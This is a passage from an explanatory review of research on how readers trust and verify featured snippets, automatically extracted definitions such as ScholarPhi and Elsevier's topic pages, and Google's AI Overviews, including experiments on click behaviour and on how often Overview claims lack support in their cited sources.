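Bink and colleagues studied how much people trust the text of featured snippets. They recruited 96 people in the United Kingdom and chose four medical questions on which most people were unsure, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. They took the right answers from systematic reviews. Each participant saw a results page for each question. One page had ten ordinary results, and the other three had a featured snippet above nine ordinary results. The snippet gave the right answer, the wrong answer or the opposite of what the participant had just said. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect results on the pages. Participants answered each question before and after seeing the page, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale.

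| Results page | Right answers before | Right answers after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary results | 69.8% | 65.6% | 3.61 | 4.41 |
| Correct snippet on top | 60.4% | 75.0% | 3.54 | 4.89 |
| Wrong snippet on top | 62.5% | 32.3% | 3.36 | 4.89 |
| Snippet against the participant's view | 60.4% | 54.2% | 3.53 | 4.57 |

A wrong snippet cut the share of right answers by almost half, but it left people exactly as confident as a correct one did. Ten ordinary results also raised confidence, which accounts for about half of the increase that followed a wrong snippet.

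The published significance tests overstate the certainty of these results, apparently because they count every participant ten times, once for each result on the page. The test statistic for the wrong snippet is 226, too large to come from 96 people. With each person counted once, the figures imply that 33 people switched from the right answer to the wrong one after a wrong snippet and only four switched the other way, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit of a correct snippet is less certain, and the small declines on the other two pages could easily be due to chance.

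Participants who had little confidence in their first answer were the most vulnerable. After seeing a wrong snippet, 80% of them gave the wrong answer, compared with 44% of those who had been confident. This is worrying because people mostly use search engines to look up things they are unsure about.

Participants also rated featured snippets as more credible than an ordinary result in the top position, at 7.8 versus 6.5 on an eleven-point scale. They found the wrong snippets more credible than the correct ones, but the experiment used only one of each per question, so the wrong ones may just have been worded more convincingly.

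Like the students in the simulator, these participants had contrary evidence on the same screen, in the results below the snippet. But those results disagreed with one another, and nothing marked the reliable ones. Participants also could not open any of the pages, so the experiment shows what people believe if they stop at the results page, but not how many would have stopped there.

Longer answers may earn even more trust. *The paradox of information abundance* (Constable, Rajsic and colleagues, 2025) compared featured snippets with answers from ChatGPT. Participants typed 20 queries, which were a mix of trivia questions and requests for instructions, such as how to stand on a surfboard. They saw each answer as text, without Google's or ChatGPT's design, so neither tool's reputation should have affected their ratings. They rated how trustworthy and easy to understand each answer was and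 how much they wanted to find out more, then took an unexpected multiple-choice test.

For the instructions, people found ChatGPT's more detailed answers more trustworthy and informative than Google's short ones, but they recognised more of the material on the test after reading Google's. The researchers suspect that fluent, plentiful text leads people to misjudge how much they have taken in. A simpler possibility is that the important points stand out better in a short answer. People who find an answer informative also have less reason to look further, although the experiment measured only their wish to read more, not whether they would.

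### How large is the effect on self-knowledge?

Several of the studies so far rely on ratings alone, but Mattes and Pieschl compared participants' ratings with scores for their answers. The 166 participants, mostly students and other young people, explained in writing such things as why cloudy nights are warmer or how the heart pumps blood. They had 15 minutes for each question and could use the internet for only some questions. When they used it, they had to write in their own words. Before and after writing, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were of giving a good answer. Two raters who did not know which answers were written with internet access scored the explanations from 0 to 7.

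Before answering, participants had an average bias score of 0.60 with the internet and 0.25 without it. After answering, the averages were 0.55 and 0.25. The difference before answering corresponds to an effect size of *d* = 0.19, which means that a randomly chosen score from the internet condition would be higher than one from the other condition about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Pieschl's earlier experiment, which this one repeated, found a much larger effect (*d* = 0.55).

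The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The reported *p*-value of 0.031 comes from a one-sided test, which could detect only greater overconfidence with the internet. A two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would have given about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

A more basic problem with using this result to support the work of Fisher and Ward is that participants rated the answer they would give with the internet's help. Anyone who overestimated what she would find online, or how well she could summarise it in 15 minutes, would get a positive bias score without mistaking anything on the web for her own knowledge. The same ambiguity arose when Fernandes and colleagues asked people to estimate their joint score with ChatGPT. Ward's work is better evidence of this specific mistake because participants predicted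 how they would do on a test without Google.

Mattes and Pieschl also tested whether people were overconfident because their idea of a good explanation differed from the scorers'. After two questions, they showed participants the scoring rubric, which gave the highest score only to explanations that included all the important elements and showed how they depend on one another. Participants then answered two more questions. Their confidence came much closer to their scores, and with the internet it was about right on average. Their explanations did not improve significantly, so the rubric had mainly changed their expectations. Practice could also have helped, since the questions with the rubric always came second, but the researchers found similar results when they compared separate groups with and without the rubric.

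Some apparent illusions of understanding may therefore be disagreements about how much a person must know to understand something. The homeowner who says she understands heat pumps may mean that she knows enough to talk to an installer, and she could be right.

Other attempts to find the effect have been less successful. Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge. The effect may still exist. If its true size were 0.19, an experiment comparing two groups of 100 people would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and a reliable test would need more than 400 people in each group. But the result suggests that the effect, if real, is too small to appear in every study.

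Some people could make large errors even if the average effect is small. In Mattes and Pieschl's experiment, bias scores varied more with the internet than without it, so some participants may have become much more overconfident while others became less so. We also can't predict from the average what would happen with another tool or kind of question, as Ward's results for easy questions show.

The effect's consequences for source checking are less clear. A slight rise in the homeowner's confidence would change her decision only if she already thought checking was barely worth the time. Across billions of searches, even rare changes of this kind could add up to many missed errors. But this assumes that people who think more highly of their own knowledge check less, and the experiments on self-knowledge did not measure whether anyone opened a source to verify an answer.

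Bittner and Storm did find that people who had searched for some information online were more likely to search for other information too. This is not what one would expect from people who had come to believe they already knew the answers. More searching doesn't show that people checked sources either, since someone can run five searches and read five snippets without opening a page.

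## Pop-up definitions in scientific papers

Checking a definition should be easier in a scientific paper than on a search page because the reader already has the source open, but finding the definition still takes effort. In *Augmenting Scientific Papers with Just-in-Time, Position-Sensitive Definitions of Terms and Symbols*, Head, Lo and colleagues (2020) watched nine people read technical texts. All but one came across confusing terms, but many were reluctant to look them up because that meant leaving a passage they were struggling to follow. The researchers then built ScholarPhi, a PDF reader that shows a definition from elsewhere in the same paper when someone clicks a term or symbol.

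*The Semantic Reader Project* (Lo, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes ten prototypes, including ScholarPhi, from a collaboration between the Allen Institute for AI and several universities. The project also runs a free public reader, which adopts features from the prototypes as they mature. In February 2023, the reader supported more than 369,000 papers.

### How ScholarPhi chooses a definition

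ScholarPhi produces a pop-up in four steps.

1. Software searches the paper for definitions, using trained language models and simple rules. One rule looks for a noun just before a symbol, so "the encoder E" gives "encoder" as the meaning of E.
2. It finds every other place where the term or symbol occurs and underlines those where it has a definition to offer.
3. If the paper defines a symbol more than once, the software picks the most recent definition before the reader's position.
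4. It shows that definition in a tooltip, a small box below the word. A link in the box takes the reader to the original sentence.

Head and colleagues give the example of a paper on clustering, or sorting data into groups. Early in the paper, *k* is the number of components in a mixture of Gaussians, a statistical model in which the data come from several bell-shaped groups. Later, *k* controls how many clusters an algorithm outputs. ScholarPhi shows the first meaning on page 2 and the second on page 8.

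If the software had missed the second definition, a reader on page 8 would see the one from page 2. It would look right, since both meanings are numbers of groups, and she could mistake the number of clusters the algorithm produced for the number of groups the data really contain. Showing the most recent definition can also fail when the software misses nothing. Mathematicians often explain a formula's symbols after the formula, so the most recent definition when the reader reaches the formula may be an old one.

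How often a missed definition leads to a wrong tooltip depends on the software's recall, *r*, which is the share of real definitions it finds. If a symbol has two definitions and the software finds each with probability *r*, independently of the other, a reader who clicks the symbol after its second definition sees the right meaning with probability *r*, the old meaning with probability *r*(1 − *r*), and nothing with probability (1 − *r*)².

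Head and colleagues' detection model had a recall of 74% on a standard test. At that rate, 74% of clicks would bring up the right meaning, 19% an old one and 7% an empty tooltip. On the paper used in their usability study, the model found only 6% of the definitions of terms and symbols. At that rate, about 6% of clicks would bring up the old meaning and 88% would bring up nothing. The model would therefore mislead readers more often at the higher recall, because at the lower one it would rarely show them anything.

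Large language models can now find more definitions, but they also return a lot of irrelevant text. *SciDef* (Kučera, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on papers that mostly concerned media bias. One setup found 86.4% of the definitions that human annotators had marked, but it returned an average of 39 candidates per paper, when the test papers contained only about five definitions each. The setup with the best overall score returned 12 per paper and found 69.7%. A tooltip has room for one definition, so the software also has to select the right candidate.

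### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

Head and colleagues tested ScholarPhi with 27 people who had read machine-learning papers, most of them doctoral students. Each participant answered three questions about the same language-processing paper, with four minutes and a different interface for each question. One interface was a plain PDF reader with search. Another added only ScholarPhi's "declutter" feature, which fades every sentence that doesn't contain the selected term. The third had all of ScholarPhi's features.

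| Compared with the plain PDF reader | Declutter only | Full ScholarPhi |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 17 seconds less (not significant) | 45 seconds less |
| Correct answers | 15 points more (not significant) | no difference |
| Share of the paper viewed | 14 points less | 25 points less |
| Confidence in the answer (1–5) | 0.19 higher (not significant) | 0.78 higher |

People were more confident with ScholarPhi but no more accurate, which looks like overconfidence. However, the study had only 27 answers per interface, so it could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy. It also measured confidence and accuracy on different scales, so no bias score can be calculated.

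The average also combines very different results. People did better with ScholarPhi on two questions, which asked about a results table and a dataset. The third question asked for every meaning of the symbol *T*, and almost all of the nine people who answered it with ScholarPhi got it wrong. The paper they were reading uses *T* for the size of a vector, as part of the name of a network layer and as the sign for transposing a matrix, but does not define all of these uses. ScholarPhi's list of definitions was therefore incomplete, but participants expected it to contain every meaning.

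The researchers extracted the definitions by hand to assess the design separately from the error-prone software, so the study did not test what happens when a definition is wrong. They planned to study errors later. The question about *T* accidentally tested what happens when a definition is missing. Participants made an omission error, as students had in the flight simulator. Head and colleagues call this an important potential drawback of such tools.

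It is harder to say whether viewing less of the paper was bad. The tool is meant to help people find answers without scrolling, but people who scroll less also have fewer chances to see a meaning of *T* that is missing from the list.

Readers did sometimes look beyond the tooltip. When they read the paper freely for 15 to 20 minutes, 18 of the 27 opened a list of definitions and 10 opened a list of the places where a term occurs. Some said they used the tool to check their understanding. In an earlier pilot study, one reader wanted links to the original passages to check definitions that the software might have extracted wrongly.

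Head and colleagues acknowledge that detection software misses many definitions, and they suggest studying how reading tools could convey uncertainty. They also propose letting authors mark their own definitions and letting readers correct the displayed ones. They left error displays and requests for corrections out of ScholarPhi because these might distract people from reading. Because the list for *T* was incomplete, readers would have needed a warning that something might be missing, and a confidence score beside each definition would not have helped.

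### The dispute over ScienceDirect's topic pages

ScholarPhi takes its definitions from the paper the reader has open. On ScienceDirect, the publisher Elsevier's database of journals and books, words in articles link to "topic pages" whose definitions usually come from other sources. Elsevier launched these pages in 2017 so that researchers could look up basic terms without leaving the site, according to Times Higher Education's *Elsevier launches free science definitions service* (2017). An Elsevier manager described the process as "completely automated", though people tested and curated the results.

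The definitions were originally sentences taken from publications. In *Generating Topic Pages for Scientific Concepts Using Scientific Publications*, Azarbonyad, Afzal and Tsatsaronis (2023) explain that software collected every sentence mentioning a concept, scored each one as a possible definition and displayed the one with the highest score. It did this separately for each scientific field. By then, more than 5.8 million articles linked to the pages, which had over 23 million visits a month.

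Elsevier's scoring model was much weaker in some fields than in others. Experts considered 70% of the sentences it accepted across all fields to be good definitions, but 38% in the social sciences. Many of the bad sentences were too general, too specific or incomplete. These figures cover all the sentences the model accepted, and the top-scoring ones on the site may have been better.

Since June 2025, AI has extracted and summarised a description from a relevant source, according to Elsevier's support page *What is a topic page?*. The page gives a "77% rate on relevance" but doesn't explain how Elsevier measured it. A relevant definition can still be wrong. If the other 23% are unsuitable and a reader would catch four in five of those by checking, checking saves her time on average when a missed error would waste more than about 5.4 times as much time as the check takes.

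In August 2025 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij looked up what colleagues mean by "domain-general" cognition and found an AI-generated definition on ScienceDirect. In a complaint in the online journal LLRX (2025), van Rooij says that cognitive scientists do not use the term that way. A second ScienceDirect definition was different, also wrong, and did not match the article it linked to. Van Rooij argues that experts can spot such errors at once but students can't, and asked Elsevier to remove the feature.

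Elsevier's helpdesk first replied that the summaries were not AI-generated and that subject-matter experts had written the extracts. After van Rooij sent screenshots, a second employee apologised and confirmed that a language model had written the definition. The employee asked Elsevier's developers to review it and, if appropriate, remove it or the whole page. Even the publisher's staff were therefore unsure where the text came from, and readers have little reason to know either. *Trusted research in the age of AI*, an Elsevier feature, also says that subject-matter experts write the summaries, while the product page *ScienceDirect Topics* advertises "AI-generated definitions" and assures teachers that the content is reliable.

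Elsevier leaves much of the checking to readers. *AI on ScienceDirect*, a support page about its AI features, warns that editors do not review every response and that AI may introduce errors. It advises readers to check the sources, compare the text with other material and consult experts if possible. But people open a topic page to avoid interrupting their reading, which these checks would do, and a definition is of little use to a student who still has to ask an expert about it.

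The complaint shows that a specialist found serious errors in some definitions, but not how common such errors are or whether they misled anyone. Van Rooij also argues that language models cannot summarise reliably at all, which is a much broader claim than these examples support.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, offer some evidence against that broader claim. They asked language models questions about texts, many of which gave familiar words special meanings. One model answered 70% correctly without a definition and 97% with the definition from the source. It scored 95% with an explanation that a model had written from the source, but only 71% with one it wrote itself from general knowledge. These tests measured how useful each explanation was to language models, so they don't show how people would respond to it.

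The experiment also shows why a correct topic page can mislead. In one contract that Wu and Xiao used, "Trademarks" covers only the names on an attached list. A general definition of trademarks would be accurate but would give a reader of the contract the wrong idea of what she has to do. Checking the source of that definition would only confirm it. She would need the definition in the contract itself, which is where ScholarPhi would search.

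### What people do with a faulty definition

The closest test of wrong definitions with human readers comes from language learning. In *Inaccuracy of an E-Dictionary and Its Influence on Chinese Language Users*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 105 Chinese undergraduates who used Youdao, a popular dictionary app. Youdao first shows a "concise" entry compiled from internet sources, and also includes established dictionaries such as Oxford and Collins. The researchers chose ten English words with poor concise entries. Students translated a sentence containing each word, first with only the concise entry available and then again with the established dictionaries.

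The concise entry for "irritant" covered only substances that irritate the body, but the sentence to translate was about a problem that annoyed someone. Of the students who relied on the concise entry, 87% scored zero, even though the sentence clearly wasn't about a chemical. With the established dictionaries, the average score for this word rose from 0.20 to 1.28 out of 2. Scores also rose for the other nine words, usually by less. Some of the improvement may have come from translating the same sentence twice. The researchers had also picked words with bad entries, so the results don't show how often the app misleads people in ordinary use.

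Only 44% of the students were satisfied with the quality of the concise entries, but 69% preferred them because they were convenient. A reader can therefore rely on a poor definition without overestimating its quality, because the better one takes another tap.

### Newer reading tools

Some newer tools write definitions instead of copying them. *34 Examples of LLM Applications in Materials Science and Chemistry* (2025) describes GlossaGen, which uses language models to find a paper's technical terms and write a glossary. *Explain Less, Understand More* (2025) tries to predict which terms a reader already knows from information such as her field and publications. Such a tool could skip familiar words that a paper uses in a special sense, and a reader who thinks she knows a word has no reason to click on it either. Such words caused the most errors in Wu and Xiao's tests, where one model got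 44% of the questions about them wrong without a definition, compared with 25% for invented words.

Other tools summarise whole passages or answer questions. *TreeReader* (2025) shows summaries of a paper's sections, which the reader can open one at a time. ScienceDirect's Reading Assistant answers questions about a single article and shows the paragraphs it used, so the reader can check the answer against them.

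A few researchers have begun to record what people do with the sources. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) compared a tool for examining the citations in AI answers with a chatbot that could discuss the cited papers. In the ten-minute task, people with the chatbot opened a median of two source papers, fewer than people with the citation tool. Some treated the chatbot as a substitute for reading, and one admitted to using it "a little too much". These counts don't measure whether people compared a claim with the text. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people had to validate a language model's answers, and they often resorted to keyword searches when the tool gave them no source passage or an inadequate one. Because checking was their assigned task, the study doesn't measure how often they would have done it unprompted.

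None of these experiments put a wrong definition in a tooltip and recorded whether readers noticed. ScholarPhi would suit such a test well. When readers reach *k* on page 8, researchers could show half of them its meaning from page 2, then ask everyone what the passage means and how sure they are, and log who clicks through to the original sentence.

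## Google's AI Overviews: do readers still open the sources?

Google's Gemini models write summaries called AI Overviews for some searches. Readers usually see the summary before any of the links and can finish without visiting a website, whereas ScholarPhi users already have the source open when they click a symbol.

In a guide for website owners, Google describes how its software makes an Overview. The system first turns one search into several. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, it may also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. It retrieves pages from the same index used for ordinary search results, and the model writes an answer from them with links to supporting pages. An Overview is therefore a generative summary that may combine several pages, so a reader who wants to check all of it may have to open more than one.

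In March 2025 the median AI Overview was 67 words long, and 88% cited at least three sources, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). People can't turn Overviews off, but a "Web" filter shows only links. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that they "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to click the supporting links and try other results too.

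### What happened when researchers hid the Overviews

The best evidence on whether readers still open the sources comes from a randomised field experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, who work at the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, their April 2026 draft paper, describes how they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They accepted only people who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks on a desktop computer.

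The extension randomly assigned 1,065 people to three groups. Google looked the same as always for 396 of them. For another 374, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. The researchers observed each person for up to two weeks in January and February 2026.

The first two groups made 70,132 searches, and Google produced an Overview for about 42% of them. The extension could detect an Overview even when it was about to hide it, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search with and without one. These are the results in the April draft:

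| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an Overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Other searches** | | |
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

The two groups did not differ significantly on the other searches, where the extension left the results pages unchanged. This makes it unlikely that one group generally clicked more than the other.

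*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports in its June revision that when an Overview appears, people click 39.8% less on outside sites (not counting ads), and the number of searches without such a click rises by 34.5%. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the revision covers 68,089 searches, with 0.37 clicks per search when Overviews were shown and 0.62 when they were hidden. The share of searches without a click was 73% with Overviews and 54% without them.

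The revision also includes a second test, in which the researchers switched the groups after the first two weeks. People who lost their Overviews began to click more, and people who gained them began to click less, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. Participants could uninstall the extension by then, but about 60% kept it.

Overviews account for only some of the searches that end without a visit to a website. Of every 100 searches with an Overview, 73 ended that way, but 54 would have done so anyway, because people rephrase a search or find what they need in the previews under the links. The Overview accounts for the other 19, or about two in five of the 46 searches that would otherwise have led to a website. Across all searches, including those that never triggered an Overview, the April draft reports 0.52 clicks per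 search with Overviews and 0.64 without, a drop of about 19%.

The lost clicks came mainly from searches for information, which made up 71% of the total in the revision. The researchers found no clear effect when people wanted a particular website or something to buy, though they had fewer such searches to analyse. Overviews therefore seem to replace visits mostly when people want to learn something, which is when reading the source could teach them most.

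If people skipped websites because they trusted AI too much, we would expect hiding Overviews to increase clicks most among those who trusted AI most. Participants had rated their trust in AI-generated information before the experiment. In the April draft, the increase was somewhat larger for the more trusting half, but the difference could be due to chance. Comfort with AI tools predicted the increase better. Hiding Overviews added 0.28 clicks per search for people who were comfortable with such tools and 0.15 for everyone else. The increase was also larger for people over 37. These results don't show whether participants relied on Overviews too much, since people who are comfortable with AI may also be better at judging when an Overview is enough.

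The AI Mode group clicked even less, at 0.36 clicks per search. But many of its members uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

### Does it matter that the Overview is at the top?

Overviews reduced clicks only when they were above everything else on the page. In the April draft, people made 0.32 clicks per search when they saw an Overview at the top and 0.60 when the extension hid it. When the Overview was further down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. More than 87% of Overviews were at the top, according to the revision.

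Agarwal and Sen warn against concluding from this that Google could restore most of the lost visits by moving Overviews down the page. Google chose the positions, and it may place Overviews lower for certain kinds of search. There is a sign of this in their figures, as people clicked more on the searches where the Overview would have been lower even when it was hidden (0.69 clicks against 0.60). Perhaps people making these searches wanted a website regardless of the summary.

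The Overview's position could still be the reason readers click less. When the extension hid an Overview at the top of the page, the first three results gained the most clicks, and clicks on the first result nearly doubled. An Overview at the top pushes these links down the page. To test whether position matters, researchers would have to vary it at random.

### Equally satisfied either way

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. People who had seen Overviews and people who had not gave almost identical ratings of around four out of five. Over 95% of both groups said they had noticed no change in their search results or weren't sure, so participants are unlikely to have clicked more because they had guessed what the researchers wanted.

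Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews divert visits from websites without measurably improving people's experience of search. Courtney Radsch, who advocates tighter rules for Google and discussed the paper at a webinar, also argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026) that users gain nothing measurable, but the article's full headline omits the word "measurable". The survey can't show that users gain nothing at all. Agarwal told Eric Seufert, in the podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that people might not remember a slight gain in convenience two weeks later. The questions were also about Google Search in general, and more than half of the searches had no Overview to begin with. The survey could detect a large change, since people in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction more than a point lower, but it might have missed a few seconds saved on each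 search.

The ratings are some evidence against the idea that summaries make people overconfident by making answers feel easy to obtain. People who saw Overviews did not rate information as easier to find, as we would expect if Overviews made searching feel much easier. But a feeling of ease during one search could still affect how a reader judges that answer, even if she has forgotten the feeling by the time of the survey.

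The ratings also don't show whether people ended up with correct beliefs. In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, people were just as confident after a wrong featured snippet as after a correct one. People who accept a wrong Overview may still be satisfied with their search.

### What 900 Americans did on their own devices

Before this experiment, the most prominent evidence came from Pew Research Center, which analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. An Overview appeared in 18% of their 68,879 distinct searches. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the Overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% for other pages.

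Part of the gap in clicks could come from the searches themselves, because Pew didn't compare the same searches with and without an Overview. Overviews appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of her bank wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not need to visit any website.

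Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, later used a statistical model to adjust for the length and form of each search and each person's general tendency to click. Both gaps remained, although the gap in clicks was smaller for longer searches. People who asked questions were more likely to end their session even without an Overview, and an Overview made less difference for them. Chapekis and colleagues state that their data cannot show cause and effect. Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which was able to test cause and effect, found a relative drop only a little smaller than the one in Pew's raw figures.

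The absolute figures are much further apart. For searches without an Overview, Pew recorded a click on a result in 15% of visits, while about half of those in the experiment led to an outside site. Pew's method probably explains part of the gap. Pew knew which pages people visited but not which results they had seen, so it ran the same searches again in April and counted a click only if the next page a person visited was among the April results. If a result had since dropped off the page, Pew would have recorded a click on it as leaving Google for some other site. Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. The criticism of the methodology has some merit for the absolute click rates.

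Both studies found that people rarely click the links inside an Overview. In the experiment, these links received about 7% of the clicks on searches with an Overview, according to Radsch, which works out at roughly three clicks per 100 Overviews. Sen told Seufert that the experiment's figure of 7 or 8% was higher than Pew's, but Pew's 1% is a share of visits, and as a share of clicks it would be about 11%. Pew also counted only the first three links, so it may have missed a few clicks on the rest.

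People report clicking the links more often than either study recorded. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, and 28% said they rarely or never did. If a third of people clicked even half the time, there would be at least 16 clicks per 100 answers, several times the rate in either study. The survey covered different people and relied on memory, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people overestimate how often they open the sources.

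### Google's argument about click quality

Google maintains that most of the visits websites lose to Overviews have little value. Reid (2025), Google's head of Search, writes in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year, and that "quality clicks", after which people don't quickly go back to the results, had increased slightly. Someone who wants to know when the next full moon is may be satisfied with the Overview, while someone who wants to explore a topic will still click.

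In April 2026 Reid repeated the argument in a Bloomberg podcast (summarised in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*). Reid said that Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", and that a person who was going to spend five minutes on an article still wants to. Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* points out that Reid gave no data to support this.

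Agarwal and Sen tested the claim in the June revision. If Overviews mostly removed bounces, hiding the Overviews should bring the bounces back and make the average visit worse. They compared how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often a visit ended within ten seconds without any interaction, and how long people stayed. They found no significant difference in any of these. In both groups, about four in ten clicks led back to the results and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds, Search Engine Journal reports.

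Reid's argument would predict a much higher bounce rate when Overviews were hidden, as a rough calculation shows. With Overviews, 100 searches produced 37 clicks, of which about seven were bounces by the ten-second measure. Hiding the Overviews added 25 clicks. If all of these had been bounces, the bounce rate would have risen to 51%; if half had been, to about 31%. It stayed at around 18%, so the extra visits seem to have been much like the others.

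Google may be measuring something else. Sen told Seufert, for example, that the experiment could not track purchases and that Google has far more data on particular kinds of user.

Reid's claim about total clicks could also be true if each Overview reduces clicks but people search more. The April draft reports no significant effect on the number of searches. People with Overviews averaged 98 searches over the two weeks, and hiding Overviews lowered this by an estimated five, with a margin of error from 22 fewer searches to 12 more. Any extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks during the experiment. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw them made about 16 clicks in two weeks, and people who did not made between 23 and 24. The result could be different if people's habits change over a year or more.

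Google has since begun showing website owners how many clicks they get from its AI features, Wilson-Beales (2026) reports in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*. Google says that half of the sites that appear in those features daily have a higher click rate there than in Search overall. This was not true of most of the sites Wilson-Beales checked, but they were not a representative sample. The figures can't show how many visits a site would have had without an Overview.

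Even if Google were right about bounces, these short visits can still help readers avoid false beliefs. A reader who doubts a sentence in an Overview might open the cited page, find the relevant line and return to the results eight seconds later. Google recommends this kind of checking on its help page but would not count the visit as a quality click.

### What a missing click means

When a search ends at the Overview, the person may have found her answer, accepted a claim without checking it, or both. Someone who looks up the date of the full moon has little reason to check the answer, because a mistake would do little harm. A homeowner who asks about heat pumps and doesn't check the answer could miss an installer's warning about backup heaters. Both searches look the same in the data, as would a search by someone who ignored the Overview and gave up.

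The experiment puts a rough upper limit on how often people check sources. Readers have to open a source to check an Overview against it, and only 27% of searches with an Overview led to any outside site. The true rate of checking is probably well below this, because many of those visitors will have gone straight to a result without reading the Overview. Some people may have checked a claim through a later search, but this is unlikely to raise the rate much.

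Most of the visits that Overviews replaced were not made to check an answer either. Without an Overview, the homeowner would have opened the installer's guide to get her answer and come across the warning along the way. Whether she also ends up with a false belief depends on how often Overviews are wrong, which click data cannot measure.

Click counts can also miss some of the checking readers do. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study of several AI assistants in which people hovered over references, which can bring up a short preview, more often than they clicked them. People used ChatGPT's references most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from assistants whose references were less accurate. A preview may show that a source is a hospital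 and not a forum, but it rarely shows enough to tell whether the source supports the claim.

People who do click may have more reason to check than search users once had. In a Reuters Institute survey on news, reported by The Decoder, only 4% of people in 27 markets said they always or often clicked from chatbots to original sources. The figure is low partly because few people use chatbots for news. Among chatbot users who did click through, 44% said they did so to verify facts and 43% to check the source, far more than among people who clicked from search engines or social media. These figures are again self-reported.

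Agarwal and Sen did not set out to separate these possibilities. Their preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists clicks, scrolling, time on the results page and time on the pages people visited, along with a survey about their search experience. None of these shows whether people understood what they read or compared it with a source. The experiment is strong evidence that Overviews make people open fewer websites, but it can't show whether they became overconfident.

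An AI answer above a list of links doesn't always keep people from opening articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment from autumn 2024 in which 37,561 readers searched *The Washington Post*'s archive on the newspaper's own site. Some saw only ordinary results, while others also saw an AI answer above them that cited up to five articles. With the answer, the share of searches that led to a click on an ordinary result was 21 percentage points lower, and the share that led to a click on a cited article was 14 points higher. Readers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so the number of articles read per person rose by 6%.

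These readers had come to a newspaper's website, probably to read articles, and every link led to another page of the same newspaper. Someone who asks Google a question may want only the answer. Google also has less reason to send people to other companies' sites than a newspaper has to send them to its own articles. Lee and colleagues note that readers may click for more detail, to verify an answer or to fill gaps in it, and that those who don't click may be either satisfied or disengaged. Some of the *Post*'s readers may have opened a cited article out of curiosity rather than doubt.

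## Errors in automatic summaries and their effect on belief

Opening fewer websites does readers little harm if AI Overviews match their sources. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) compared thousands of Overviews with the pages they cite and found that the pages did not support about one claim in nine. Many of those claims may still be true, and the comparison contained some errors. Other researchers have found that summaries can change what people think and what they would buy, at least when the summaries are one-sided or wrong.

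### Checking an Overview claim by claim

Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, the researchers' software collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States and ran them in a browser with no search history. Of the 55,393 searches, 7,583 produced an Overview. The software saved each Overview and the text of the pages it cited, typically eight per Overview.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each one with the full text of the cited pages. For example, one Overview described Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight of April 2026, as orbiting the Moon. According to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit, so the claim belonged under "incorrect", one of five labels.

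| Label | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The claim itself | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Passages that conflict with each other about the claim | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A statement that contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the unsupported claims, 11.0% of the total before rounding. Omission, the most common failure, means that the Overview makes a claim that the cited pages omit. The homeowner's summary had the opposite fault, because it left out the backup heater. This method can't detect missing facts, however important, because it starts from the claims in the Overview.

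Unsupported claims were concentrated in some Overviews. About 42% of Overviews had none, but if such claims occurred at random, an Overview with the average of 13 claims would have only a 22% chance of containing none. In 205 Overviews (2.7%), fewer than half of the claims were supported.

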